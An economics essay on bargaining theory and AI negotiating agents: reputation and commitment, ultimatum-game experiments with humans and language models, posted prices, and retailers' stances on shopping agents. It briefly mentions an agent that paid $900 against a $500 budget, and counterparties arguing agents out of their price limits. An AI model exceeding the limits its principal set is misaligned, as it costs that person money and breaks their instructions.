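A bargainer may also gain from a commitment she has not made, if the other side can't rule it out. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) analysed a negotiation in which each side has a small chance of being obstinate, meaning that it always demands the same share and refuses anything less. Ordinary bargainers can yield at any time and prefer an early deal, but they still open with the obstinate demand. Any other opening would reveal that they can yield, and the other side would then wait for them to do so. Both sides therefore hold out, and the talks become a war of attrition.

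Levin's lecture notes *Bargaining and Reputation* (2006), named after the paper, work through a simple version that fits the bicycle. Suppose 1% of sellers and 1% of buyers are obstinate and demand $32 of the $40. Each day of delay reduces the value of a deal by 3%. The seller asks for $92 and the buyer offers $68. Either can end the talks by accepting the other's price, which gives them a gain of $8.

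Each day the buyer can accept and take his $8. Waiting until tomorrow costs him 3% of that, or 24 cents, but the seller might give in, which would raise his gain by $24. The cost and the expected benefit balance if the chance of that is 1%. If the chance were higher he would wait, and if it were lower he would already have accepted. So in equilibrium the seller yields with a probability of 1% a day, and the same reasoning gives the buyer's probability of yielding.

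Only ordinary bargainers ever yield, so each day of refusal makes it more likely that the other side is obstinate. The probability rises from 1% to about 10% after 230 days and reaches 100% after about 460, when every ordinary bargainer has given in. Both sides have to reach this point on the same day. If the seller's obstinacy became certain first, an ordinary buyer would yield at once. An ordinary seller who foresaw this would have stopped yielding shortly before, which contradicts the steady 1% daily chance of yielding.

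Half of these negotiations end within about 35 days, and only one in 10,000 never ends, because that happens only when both bargainers are obstinate. But an ordinary bargainer expects to gain only $8, no more than by surrendering on the first day, because delay uses up most of the rest of the surplus. If each day of delay cost 0.3% instead of 3%, ordinary bargainers would hold out ten times as long and still expect $8 each. Agents that lose almost nothing by waiting a day could therefore waste as much of the surplus as impatient people do, over a longer period.

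Small differences in reputation have large effects. Suppose the chance that the seller is obstinate is 5%, while the buyer's stays at 1%. The buyer's reputation now takes longer to build than hers, so he has to make up the difference by yielding immediately with a probability of 80%. Her expected gain rises from $8 to $27.20, while his remains $8. Sellers who use the same AI agent, if it is known for never backing down, could collect this premium even if most copies of the agent were able to yield.

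But greed weakens a bargainer in this model. If 1% of each side is again obstinate, but obstinate sellers demand only $24, the buyer gives up less by accepting that price and yields at once with 90% probability. The seller then expects $22.40 and the buyer expects $16, so both do much better than when both demanded $32. Abreu and Gul show that if obstinate bargainers are extremely rare and come with many different demands, delay vanishes and patience alone determines the shares. Two equally patient sides then split the surplus evenly, as they do in Rubinstein's model when offers follow each other quickly.

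In a laboratory experiment, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, introduced bargainers with fixed demands. Participants imitated this stubbornness by making the same demands, broadly as the theory predicts. Some participants did the opposite and gave way in their opening demands.

### How software changes the conditions

Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves. If they had one, he wrote, bargaining theory would consist only of game strategy and the mechanics of communication. AI agents might supply part of what was missing. Hammond, Chan and colleagues suggest in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that autonomous agents could serve as credible commitment devices, even for actions that depend on complicated conditions.

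The weak point of a commitment at present is that the other side does not normally see an agent's instructions, and a seller who shows them could be running different ones. Hammond and colleagues point out that other agents could in theory read an agent's code, but they know of no practical application so far. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, also doubt that revealing source code is practical. That depends on the code. Nobody can yet tell from the billions of numbers inside a language model whether it will give in at $85. But a single line of ordinary software that rejects every sale below $92 is easy to read, and a marketplace could confirm that it is running. Such inspection would end the war of attrition, because an imitator could no longer pass for an obstinate agent, and it would make a real commitment fully effective.

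Fixed instructions make a commitment more believable to the extent that the agent obeys them. A price floor in the prompt is an attempted commitment that holds with probability q. Such limits can fail, as when the buyer's agent paid $900 despite a budget of $500. The other side can also try to argue the agent out of its commitment. Schelling described bargainers who persuade an opponent that his commitment does not cover the case at hand, or who shift the talks to benefits it does not mention. For example, a buyer might accept the $92 price but ask the seller to include a $12 lock, which lowers the real price to $80. Such arguments can persuade a language model. They cannot change a price check in the software, but that check will also miss the lock unless someone programmed it to subtract the lock's value.

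A human commitment usually needs a principle or a round number behind it. Schelling doubted that anyone could be really firm about a wage of $2.07½ unless some rule produced the figure. Software can hold to $91.37 as easily as to $90, so the person it negotiates for can set a demand at whatever amount seems most profitable.

Copying an agent lets the other side test its commitment in advance. As Hammond and colleagues note, the same code can run many times on different inputs, so a buyer with access to the seller's agent could haggle with a copy a thousand times before making a real offer. If the copy never yields, the buyer has good reason to believe the commitment. But if it yields after the twentieth refusal, every buyer who runs the test learns how long to hold out. The test works less well when the seller's private instructions differ from those given to the copy. A bad record does little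 to deter a principal who can delete an agent and start another under a new name.

Deadlock can be more common when the buyer and the seller use the same model. The 36% deadlock rate assumes that the two agents choose independently. If the model instead makes the same choice for both, and is firm 60% of the time, then 60% of negotiations fail and each principal gets only $8 on average. An agent that recognises it is negotiating with a copy of itself could avoid this by reasoning that both will make the same choice, so flexibility is worth $20 and firmness is worth nothing.

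A principal who can override the agent is like the third party in the house example. If the buyer knows the seller will get a notification and can approve $80 with one tap, he can refuse $92 and wait for her to accept less. Approval by a manager weakens a company's commitments in the same way. An override also gives two deadlocked agents a way out. But as Hammond and colleagues warn, a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives principals a reason to remove themselves. A seller could do so temporarily, for instance by locking the price floor until the listing expires.

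An agent can easily move first by publishing a binding price before any buyer arrives. Moving first is much harder when both principals write their instructions the night before their agents negotiate. The agents may exchange messages within milliseconds, but each one's floor was fixed before it could see the other's. Speed helps an agent only if it can read the other side's commitment before making its own, and if both agents can do that, each has a reason to race to commit first.

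## Who refuses a low offer

A seller's agent that commits first to a price of $99 for the bicycle still needs a buyer who will accept a gain of $1. If he refuses, the seller loses the $39 she hoped to make. The price she can profitably ask therefore depends on how often people refuse low offers, which economists have been measuring for more than forty years.

### Refusals in the laboratory

In 1977 the German economist Werner Güth received 1,000 marks to run experiments. Earlier bargaining studies had usually let people talk face to face, so trust, looks or an old acquaintance could affect the deal. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, recall that he wanted to exclude such influences and test whether fairness still mattered in the simplest strategic setting, a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

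Güth published the results in 1982 with two students, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze. They had 21 pairs of people divide sums of 4 to 10 marks. According to Falk, in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the average offer was 37% of the money, and a third of the proposers offered exactly half. When the participants played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and five of the 21 responders refused and got nothing.

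Thousands of experiments followed. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40% of the sum and responders refused 16% of offers. The share offered fell by less than six percentage points between the smallest sums in the data and the largest, which came to almost 18% of a country's annual income per person. Responders refused less often when more money was at stake.

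In some of these experiments, responders had to name the lowest offer they would accept before they saw the real one. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that this raised the refusal rate by about 13 percentage points. A person who writes a minimum into an AI agent's instructions does much the same thing, so people may refuse more low offers through an agent than they would if they saw each offer before deciding.

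Responders refuse low offers often enough that proposers in experiments earn most by offering 40% or half. Güth and Kocher report that responders almost always accept 40% to 50%, and that acceptance drops quickly towards zero below 20%. At a price of $84, the bicycle's buyer gets 40% of the surplus and the seller gains $24. At $92 he gets 20% and she gains $32, but the higher price earns her more on average only if more than three buyers in four accept it, and in the experiments too few responders do.

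A bicycle sale differs from these experiments in two ways that probably favour the seller. The experimenter gives the participants the money, and people who haven't earned it tend to split it evenly. When Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the two roles, hardly anyone offered half, and offers were around a third. The participants also know how much money they are dividing. A buyer who doesn't know the seller's reservation price can't tell that $92 leaves him only a fifth of the surplus, so he has less reason to feel cheated.

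### Why people turn money down

One explanation is that people dislike getting less than the other side. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt turned this into a formula in 1999. Suppose each dollar by which the seller is ahead bothers the buyer as much as losing 50 cents. At $92 he gains $8 and she gains $32, so the $24 gap bothers him as much as losing $12, and he is better off refusing. At $90 his $10 gain exactly offsets his dislike of the $20 gap. More generally, if each dollar of the gap bothers him as much as losing α dollars, he refuses any share of the total gain below α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is a quarter in the example and never exceeds one half, however large α is. That fits the finding that people hardly ever refuse an even split.

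People's responses depend on where an offer comes from, which the formula can't capture because it contains only amounts of money. Sally Blount found in 1995 that people accepted unequal offers more readily when a computer had drawn them at random. Later experiments found that people are also more willing to accept them when the proposer had no even split to offer. These results fit a theory Matthew Rabin proposed in 1993, in which people are willing to pay to hurt someone who meant to treat them badly. People still refuse some random offers, so dislike of inequality matters too.

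Ken Binmore instead attributes refusals to habits that people bring into the laboratory. In everyday life we deal with the same people repeatedly, so it is sensible to refuse a bad offer today because accepting it invites another tomorrow. People then keep refusing even with strangers they will never meet again. If this is right, behaviour should change as people get used to a new environment. Proposers do offer less with experience, but Oosterbeek and colleagues found no clear effect of experience on refusals. Winter and Zamir (2005), in *An experiment with ultimatum bargaining in a changing environment*, tested the idea more directly by mixing computer programs with human players. Some programs played an even split and others played one that gave the proposer much more. People behaved significantly differently depending on which programs were present, so a market full of AI agents could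 change what its human participants offer and accept.

### When a machine makes the offer

A language model chooses its offer, unlike Blount's random draw, but many people would hesitate to say it means to insult anyone. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) summarises experiments with algorithmic opponents, which have given mixed results. In a 2022 experiment, many responders preferred a human opponent even when this cost them money. In one from 2024, people treated human and algorithmic opponents much alike. In another from 2025, people refused unfavourable offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person.

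Fu and colleagues ran an experiment at the University of Osaka in March 2026 with 78 participants, most of them students. In each of ten rounds, a first mover and a responder divided 100 points. They could make up to three offers, with the first mover making the first and third. Each refusal reduced the value of the first mover's points by 40% and the responder's by 60%. If both cared only about money, the first mover would open by offering 16 points, because the responder could refuse and keep 40 points at the second stage, but the refusal would reduce their value to 16.

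A third of the participants bargained with each other. Another third faced GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, and knew that its points went to nobody. The rest also faced GPT-5.4, but its points could become a person's pay, because each participant had a 50% chance of receiving what the AI earned in the same role against another participant, instead of their own earnings.

| | Person against person | Person against AI | Person against AI whose points may pay a person |
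|---|---|---|---|
| Average first offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Offers below half that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

People offered the AI less than they offered each other. They were about as willing to accept an unequal offer from the AI as from a person, though in the last five rounds they refused offers from people significantly more often. Those who had faced the AI reported less anger and disappointment, and were less likely to say they had retaliated against unfair offers. This fits the view that people refuse partly to punish bad intentions. Of the 130 negotiations between two people, 11 ended without a deal, compared with 5 of the 520 that involved the AI.

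The right-hand column is closer to commerce, where an AI agent always earns money for someone. Refusals almost disappeared, presumably because a refusal could cost a person money. The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages suggest, because each group had only 26 people, who each made several decisions. The payment rule also halved the chance that a participant's own result would count. The person who might lose money was a fellow participant, and people may feel more sympathy for a fellow participant than for a company like Walmart.

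Knowing that a person would benefit did not make people more generous to the AI. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, found something similar in a much larger online experiment. In its main part, 2,905 people played the ultimatum game and four other games, either with another person or with ChatGPT deciding on a person's behalf. A person received the money in both cases, but participants offered less when ChatGPT was deciding. The way people treated the AI lowered expected payoffs in the ultimatum game by 10%. When participants could not tell whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, they behaved much as they did towards people.

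So a principal who openly sends an AI agent can expect slightly lower offers from people. If the Osaka result holds up, the principal can also make lower offers without being refused more often, which means that people restrain proposers less than they normally would.

### What language models offer and accept

If the agent receives the ultimatum, its readiness to refuse matters. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six language models to play both roles, with $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 to divide. The model decided for itself in some prompts and advised a human in others, and the other side was either a person or another AI. Araujo and Uhlig ran each combination 50 times, starting afresh each time. Five of the six models were small enough to run on a laptop, so the results do not describe the strongest systems.

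| Model | Average share offered | Average minimum share it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 67.9% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 mini came close to the money-only solution both when making offers and when responding to them. The lowest offer it would accept averaged the equivalent of about nine cents of the bicycle's $40 surplus. Mistral and the smaller Llama offered the other side well over half, which human proposers rarely do.

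The averages cover offers that varied widely with the wording of the prompt. The larger Llama offered about 90% when it played for itself against another AI, but advised human proposers to offer roughly 20%. Four of the six models offered 7 to 27 percentage points more when the responder was a person, while Gemma offered 24 points less. Higher stakes reduced the offers of four models, left GPT-5 mini's unchanged and increased Gemma's.

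Araujo and Uhlig also read the models' reasons for their offers. Even for the most generous offers, the usual reason was that giving more was safer, because a refusal would leave the proposer with nothing. Mistral, for example, advised a human to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI to avoid ending up with nothing. In the abstract of a later version, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the seemingly altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk".

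This explanation is only partly convincing. Araujo and Uhlig themselves warn that a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of how it reached a number. The larger Llama offered another AI about 92% of $10, but its stated minimum from one was about 2%, so the offer can't have come from a realistic estimate of the risk of refusal. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) compared the ultimatum game with a dictator game, in which the other side can't refuse. A proposer who gives money away to avoid refusals should give less in the dictator game, but only five of their ten models did.

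A proposer who misjudges what the other person will refuse can lose money by offering too little or too much. To estimate the loss, Araujo and Uhlig assumed that a person refuses any offer below 25% of the total. GPT-5 mini advised human proposers to offer other people only a few percent, which is correct in the textbook game, where the responder accepts any positive offer, but few people behave that way. Under the 25% assumption, following this advice would lose proposers about 92% of what they could have gained.

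Consumer chatbots seem to be less extreme. Gu repeated the experiment in *Is AI Becoming More Human?* with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini, and all five offered between 30% and 47%, about as much as people do. Similarly, 253 of GPT-5.4's 260 first offers in Osaka were 40 points.

### What agents do to the restraint

A seller keeps her price down because some buyers would refuse a higher one, and she usually can't tell which. Suppose some buyers send compliant agents, which accept any gain, while the rest refuse to pay more than $84. If the seller asks $84, everyone buys and she gains $24 per sale. If she asks $99, she gains $39 per sale, but only the compliant agents buy. The higher price earns her more in total once compliant agents represent more than about 62% of buyers. Everyone then faces a price of $99, and the stubborn buyers go without a bicycle. When there are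 fewer compliant agents, the stubborn buyers keep the price at $84 for everyone. But if the seller can recognise the compliant agents, she can charge them $99 however few they are.

Some models would accept low offers for their principals without further instructions. Four of the six that Araujo and Uhlig tested had an average minimum acceptable offer below 20%, about the level at which most people refuse. Five of the six also accepted less when advising a human responder than when the money was their own, the opposite of what an agent should do.

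GPT-5.4 behaved differently in Osaka. It refused 18% of the offers below half, about as often as people did. But in 40 of the 41 cases where it turned down a first offer, its counteroffer would have left it with less than it had refused. The counteroffers averaged 58 or 59 points for the human, close to the 60 that a purely self-interested player would offer at that stage. The model evidently worked out the self-interested choice when making counteroffers but did not apply the same calculation to first offers, where it would have favoured accepting anything above 16. A proposer who met this agent repeatedly would still learn to avoid very low offers.

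An agent with a fixed minimum could deter low offers more reliably than a person, who may give in when faced with one. The evidence for this comes from people and simulations. In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, binding minimums secured roughly even splits for responders. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) describes simulated populations in which humans and AI agents play the ultimatum game and successful strategies spread. Fewer agents were needed to secure fair offers when they enforced fairness strategically than when they were fair unconditionally.

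Neither result shows that a language model will keep to such an instruction when the other side argues with it. The simulated players also know the size of the surplus, as the people in the experiments did, but an agent buying a bicycle doesn't. If its principal tells it to pay no more than $84, it will refuse a higher price both from a greedy seller who would accept $60 and from an honest one who can't go below $90.

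## Posted prices as ultimatums to everyone

A seller rarely knows how much the next buyer would pay, so she can't set an ultimatum just below his limit. But she may know from past sales or similar listings how buyers' limits vary, which is enough to work out which price earns her the most on average.

### The best price for an unknown buyer

Let c be the least the seller would accept, and F(p) the fraction of buyers whose limit is below p. At a posted price of p, a fraction 1 − F(p) of buyers accept, and the seller gains p − c from each sale. She therefore chooses p to maximise (p − c)(1 − F(p)).

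Suppose a buyer's limit for the bicycle is equally likely to be anywhere between $50 and $100, and the seller would accept as little as $60. If the seller posts a price of $80, she has a 40% chance of gaining $20, for an average gain of $8. At $70 she has a 60% chance of gaining $10, and at $90 she has a 20% chance of gaining $30, so her average gain at either price is $6.

At $80, raising the price by a dollar would add 40 cents to her average gain, because she would collect the extra dollar in the 40% of cases where she sells. It would also cost her 40 cents, because 2% of buyers have a limit between $80 and $81 and each would have brought her $20. In general, the two effects balance when p = c + (1 − F(p))/f(p), where f(p) is the density of buyers with a limit close to p.

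At this price, the seller loses every buyer with a limit between $60 and $80, which is half of the buyers with whom a deal could have benefited both sides. If every worthwhile sale took place, the two sides together would gain $16 on average. At $80, the seller gets $8 of this and the buyer $4, and the other $4 is lost. The loss is only a quarter of the possible gain because the buyers who walk away are those with the least to gain.

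### Who sets the price

Now suppose that neither side knows the other's limit, and each limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer's limit is higher half the time, and the gap then averages 1/3, so the full surplus averages 1/6.

If the seller makes an ultimatum and her limit is s, her best price is (1 + s)/2, halfway between her limit and the highest limit the buyer could have. The buyer accepts with probability (1 − s)/2, and she then gains (1 − s)/2. Her average gain is (1 − s)²/4, and his is half of that. Averaged over all values of s, she gets 1/12 and he gets 1/24. If he makes the ultimatum, he gets 1/12 and she gets 1/24.

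A marketplace could instead fix the price at 1/2 for everyone. A sale then takes place when the seller's limit is below 1/2 and the buyer's is above it, which happens a quarter of the time. Each side gains an average of 1/4 per sale, or 1/16 per meeting. An ultimatum also leads to a sale in a quarter of all meetings, half of those where a deal could have benefited both sides.

| Who sets the price | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Total | Worthwhile deals completed |
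|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, by ultimatum | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1/8 | 50% |
| Buyer, by ultimatum | 1/24 | 1/12 | 1/8 | 50% |
| Neutral marketplace, at 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 50% |

The total in every row is three quarters of the full surplus, so who sets the price affects only how the two sides divide it. The totals are exactly equal because the limits are evenly spread. Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, prove more generally that when buyers' and sellers' limits follow the same distribution, the best neutral price is the average limit, which always secures at least half of the full surplus.

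A neutral price also gives neither principal a reason to misstate their limit to anyone, because nothing they say can change the price. Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson showed in 1987 that, without outside money, essentially only fixed prices have this property.

### Why a seller who can commit should not haggle

*Optimal Selling Strategies* (Riley and Zeckhauser, 1983) shows that a seller who posts $80 should not try to earn more by going down to $70 for buyers who refuse, provided she can commit to her plan and buyers know it.

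Suppose she asks $80 and, if the buyer refuses, tosses a coin to decide whether to offer $70 or end the talks. A buyer with a limit of $85 would gain $5 by accepting at once. He refuses, because an even chance of gaining $15 is worth $7.50 on average. Only buyers with limits of $90 or more accept the first price. The possible discount therefore lowers the seller's average earnings per buyer from $8 to $6, with $4 coming from those who accept at once and $2 from those who wait for the coin.

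The coin example also shows why no haggling plan can beat the best posted price. Buyers with limits above $90 always get the bicycle, and those with limits between $70 and $90 get it half the time. The result would be the same if she tossed the coin in the morning and posted either $70 or $90 for the day, and each of those prices is worth $6 to her on average. Riley and Zeckhauser prove that every haggling plan is equivalent to a lottery between posted prices, and a lottery can't earn more on average than the best price in it.

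The best price depends on how many other buyers might come. In one example, the most each buyer will pay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the seller has no use for the item, and attracting each buyer costs her 0.01. She should ask 0.5 of the last possible buyer but close to 0.9 when many remain. If she is unsure what buyers in general will pay, she learns from refusals, and she may even have reason to raise the price after one.

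The rule has exceptions. It assumes that buyers don't mind risk. Buyers who would pay a lot and fear losing the item may accept a high price rather than gamble on a lower offer, and *Possibly Final Offers* shows that a seller can then profit from an offer that may or may not be her last. Riley and Zeckhauser also leave out differences in how much buyers dislike haggling. A shop can gain from those differences if the customers who would pay most are also the least willing to haggle.

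### When the seller cannot hold her price

Riley and Zeckhauser remark that a vendor who could get away with it would call the price fixed and cut it whenever a sale was about to fail. Antique shops sometimes do this. But buyers learn to expect the cut. After a buyer refuses $80, the seller knows that his limit is probably lower, so her best next price is $70, then $65 if he refuses again. A buyer who foresees this won't pay $80.

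Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that this problem could eliminate a monopolist's power. If a seller of something durable can cut her price at any moment, she competes with her own future offers, and the price falls almost immediately to the least she would accept. Economists call this the Coase conjecture and have since proved it for many settings.

Its strength depends on how much each round of waiting costs. Suppose that only the bicycle's seller makes offers, the buyer knows she would accept $60, and delay reduces the value of a deal equally for both. In the simplest equilibrium:

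| Cost of waiting one round | Her first price | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|
| She commits to one price | $80.00 | $8.00 |
| 25% of the deal's value | $73.33 | $5.33 |
| 1% | $63.64 | $1.45 |
| 0.01% | $60.40 | $0.16 |

The right to make every offer gave the seller the whole surplus when each side knew the other's limit, but here it brings her almost nothing because she can't tell a buyer who won't pay $80 from one who is waiting. Software that revises prices every second puts her in the bottom row unless something prevents those revisions. Coase suggested remedies such as leasing the good or promising to buy it back, which make later price cuts costly to the seller. A price floor that she can't change until the listing expires would serve the same purpose.

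### Why some gains always go to waste

In the Coase example, nearly every worthwhile sale takes place quickly, but this depends on the buyer knowing the seller's limit. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, study the case where both limits are private and their possible ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure a deal is worthwhile. They prove that no scheme can complete every worthwhile trade if both sides join voluntarily, act in their own interest and receive no outside money.

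Getting both sides to report their limits honestly takes a subsidy. Suppose a broker asks for both limits and arranges a sale whenever the buyer's is higher. If the buyer pays only the limit the seller reported, he has no reason to understate his own. If the seller receives the limit the buyer reported, she has no reason to overstate hers. For the bicycle, the buyer would pay $60 and the seller would receive $100, so the broker would have to add $40. When both limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the broker pays 1/6 on average, which equals the entire surplus the trades create. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that any voluntary scheme that completes every worthwhile trade needs at least as large a subsidy.

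This result holds however skilled the negotiators are. Under any negotiating rules, each side's strategy could be written as a program that takes the principal's true limit as input and then follows that strategy. If a principal could gain by entering a false limit, the strategy wasn't the best one. So any bound on what honest reporting can achieve also applies to every kind of haggling between self-interested parties, whether people or AI agents do it.

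The best voluntary scheme in the 0-to-1 example completes a sale only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. It yields a surplus of 9/64, which is 84% of the full surplus, compared with 75% for the neutral price. The two sides can achieve this by naming prices simultaneously and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher, but each has to shade its price by the right amount. Kang and Vondrák point out that this requires correct beliefs about the other side, which a fixed price does not need. The extra 9% of the surplus is a modest gain for the added complexity.

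Sometimes a posted price loses no worthwhile trades. If every possible buyer values the item more than every possible seller, a price between the two groups' values is acceptable to everyone. Myerson and Satterthwaite give another case, in which the seller's limit is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A price of 2 completes every worthwhile trade there.

### Haggling and fixed prices on eBay

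Since 2006, eBay has let sellers post a price and invite offers below it. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus and colleagues, 2020) studied the offers and counteroffers on more than 25 million such listings. About a third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, as theory predicts when both sides know each other's limits. Most of the others ended in a delayed deal or no deal. Buyers and sellers also liked to make and accept offers halfway between the last two offers, which existing theories didn't explain. *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern in seven settings, from rickshaw rides to trade tariffs, and showed that it can be consistent with self-interest.

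In *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, Freyberger and Larsen (2023) examined 14,557 negotiations over 44 products to separate deadlocks from cases in which the seller valued the item more than the buyer did. They used the offers to infer each side's possible price limits, under fairly mild assumptions about behaviour. One popular phone sold in 26.6% of negotiations, but the buyer valued it more than the seller did in at least 46.5%, so at least 43% of the worthwhile deals failed. For the median product, at least 35% failed, and this minimum ranged from 13% to 53% across products.

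Haggling on eBay isn't necessarily better than posting a price, even though a posted price loses half of the worthwhile deals in the uniform example. The 35% for eBay is a minimum, and real limits may not follow the example's distribution. The eBay sample also leaves out buyers who paid the list price or left without making an offer.

Some of these sellers already used a simple bargaining agent. They could give eBay two secret thresholds, and its software accepted every offer above the higher one and refused every offer below the lower one. Freyberger and Larsen found that the minimum share of failed deals was 10 percentage points lower when sellers did this. Sellers who set thresholds may differ from others in other ways, so the software may not account for the whole difference.

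Online sellers meanwhile moved from auctions to mostly posted prices, according to *Auctions versus Posted Prices in Online Markets* (Einav, Farronato and colleagues, 2018). On eBay, the share of sales made at posted prices rose from 21.1% in 2005 to 51.6% in 2009, excluding less common formats such as haggled listings. In 2000 The Economist had thought the internet might instead create a permanent worldwide bazaar in which no price stayed fixed for long.

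Einav and colleagues found that most of this change came from sellers switching formats, rather than from changes in the types of sellers or goods. When they compared cases in which one seller offered the same item both ways, auctions brought 4.7% less than posted prices in 2003 and 16.5% less in 2009, although auctions remained more likely to end in a sale. Stronger competition explains part of the shift, but a fall in buyers' demand for auctions explains more. Buyers apparently became less willing to go to the trouble of bidding, which an AI agent could do for them.

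### What AI agents change

When AI agents make negotiation easy, several practical reasons for fixed prices disappear. Riley and Zeckhauser mention that a department store without fixed prices would have to tell every salesperson which discounts are acceptable and watch for collusion with customers. Software can follow such instructions at almost no cost. But their main argument still holds because it already assumes that haggling is no burden to the buyer, which fits AI agents better than people. Many shoppers pay $80 without asking for a discount, but an agent can ask every time, so a seller who sometimes grants discounts will grant far more of them. She also loses the chance to charge more to people who hate haggling, since their agents can do it for them.

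The case against haggling concerns negotiations over a single price. Walmart's suppliers moved from fixed terms to negotiated ones, but those talks covered payment terms as well as price, and trading one term against another can increase the surplus.

Agents also make it easy to return to an earlier buyer, which can raise a seller's revenue when there are only a few buyers. Riley and Zeckhauser give an example with two buyers, each with a limit of $50, $75 or $100, where $75 is twice as likely as either of the others. A seller with no use for the item earns $68.75 on average if she asks the first buyer for $75 and, if he refuses, asks the second for $50. She earns $73.44 on average if she asks the first for $87.50, then the second for $75, and returns to the first with an offer of $50 if both refuse. A first buyer with a $100 limit accepts the $87.50 offer because the item will probably be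 sold before the seller returns.

A seller's agent may also learn enough about each buyer to tailor the price. The effect on buyers depends on how much it learns:

| What the seller knows about the buyer's limit | Price of the bicycle | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the range, $50 to $100 | $80 | $8.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Whether it is above $80 | $80 or $70 | $10.00 | $5.00 | $1.00 |
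| Which $10 band it is in | $90, $80, $70 or $65 | $12.50 | $3.25 | $0.25 |
| The exact amount | His limit | $16.00 | $0 | $0 |

A little knowledge helps both sides in this example, because the seller can offer $70 to people who would otherwise have left. With more knowledge, she completes nearly every worthwhile sale but takes most of the buyers' gains.

Buyers' agents can resist a posted price by refusing to pay more than a ceiling. Suppose some buyers tell their agents to refuse any price above $70, however much they value the bicycle. If there are few such buyers, the seller keeps her price at $80 and they go without. Once they make up more than a quarter of buyers at every valuation above $70, she earns more by posting $70. Everyone who buys then pays $70, including buyers who set no ceiling and so never risked losing the bicycle.

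Comparing sellers carries no such risk, and Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect easier search to increase competition. But prices may still rise. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, model shoppers who pay too little attention to quality when price stands out, which keeps the price of better products down. If an agent gives quality its full weight, better products can become more expensive when the cheaper alternative is a poor substitute.

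A more accurate agent may also leave its principal worse off once sellers adapt to it. Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, simulated two sellers of subscriptions with complicated fees. An AI buyer with a calculator chose the best offer 84% of the time, compared with 69% for one given verified total prices. But when sellers could choose their prices and fee descriptions in response, the lowest gain consumers might end up with was 33 units with the calculator and 53 with the verified totals. This ranking is uncertain, because the advantage of verified totals ranged from −13 to 34 units when Ning resampled the scenarios.

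### How shops treat shopping agents

Agents can compare or bargain only where sellers allow them. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes retailers' policies in October 2026. The shopping channel QVC let agents complete purchases. Tapestry, a fashion group, sold through Google's AI tools but kept agents out of its own checkout. When a shopper chose a Walmart product inside Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent took over the basket. Amazon blocked outside agents, as Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026) also reported in November.

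Amazon has also gone to court over this. According to Glossy's *As AI shopping agents proliferate, both retailers and consumers have concerns*, Amazon cited customers' privacy and harm to its advertising business, and won an order that blocked the AI company Perplexity from its site. Yet Amazon sends its own agent to other shops. Guo and colleagues report that Amazon's shopping service lists more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, and that the agent can buy tens of millions of them. eBay, where haggling is common, has also moved to stop independent agents from completing purchases. According to Practical Ecommerce's *Why Marketplaces Block AI Shopping Agents*, both companies cite security and user experience, but control is the likelier motive.

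The technical standards for agents' purchases began with listed prices. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. In that version, the shop's server returns the total, and the agent can change the items or the delivery, pay, or cancel, but it has no command for proposing a lower price. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same month, the merchant signs a basket at a stated price and the customer approves it. A customer who will be away can instead sign an instruction with a price limit. However, a seller who sees a limit of $100 has little reason to charge $80.

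Neither standard prevents two agents from bargaining in ordinary messages and bringing the agreed price to the checkout. But the shop must be willing to issue a special price, and an agent offered only a standard checkout faces an ultimatum.

### Is one price for everyone fairer?

A uniform price protects people who bargain badly. Einav and colleagues found that frequent eBay buyers got better bargains in auctions than others, and haggling probably rewards experience similarly. If agents haggle, people with better agents have the advantage, whereas a posted price is the same for everyone, including people with a weak agent or none. Buyers can also see what others pay, so a seller can't quietly charge more to those who seem desperate or uninformed.

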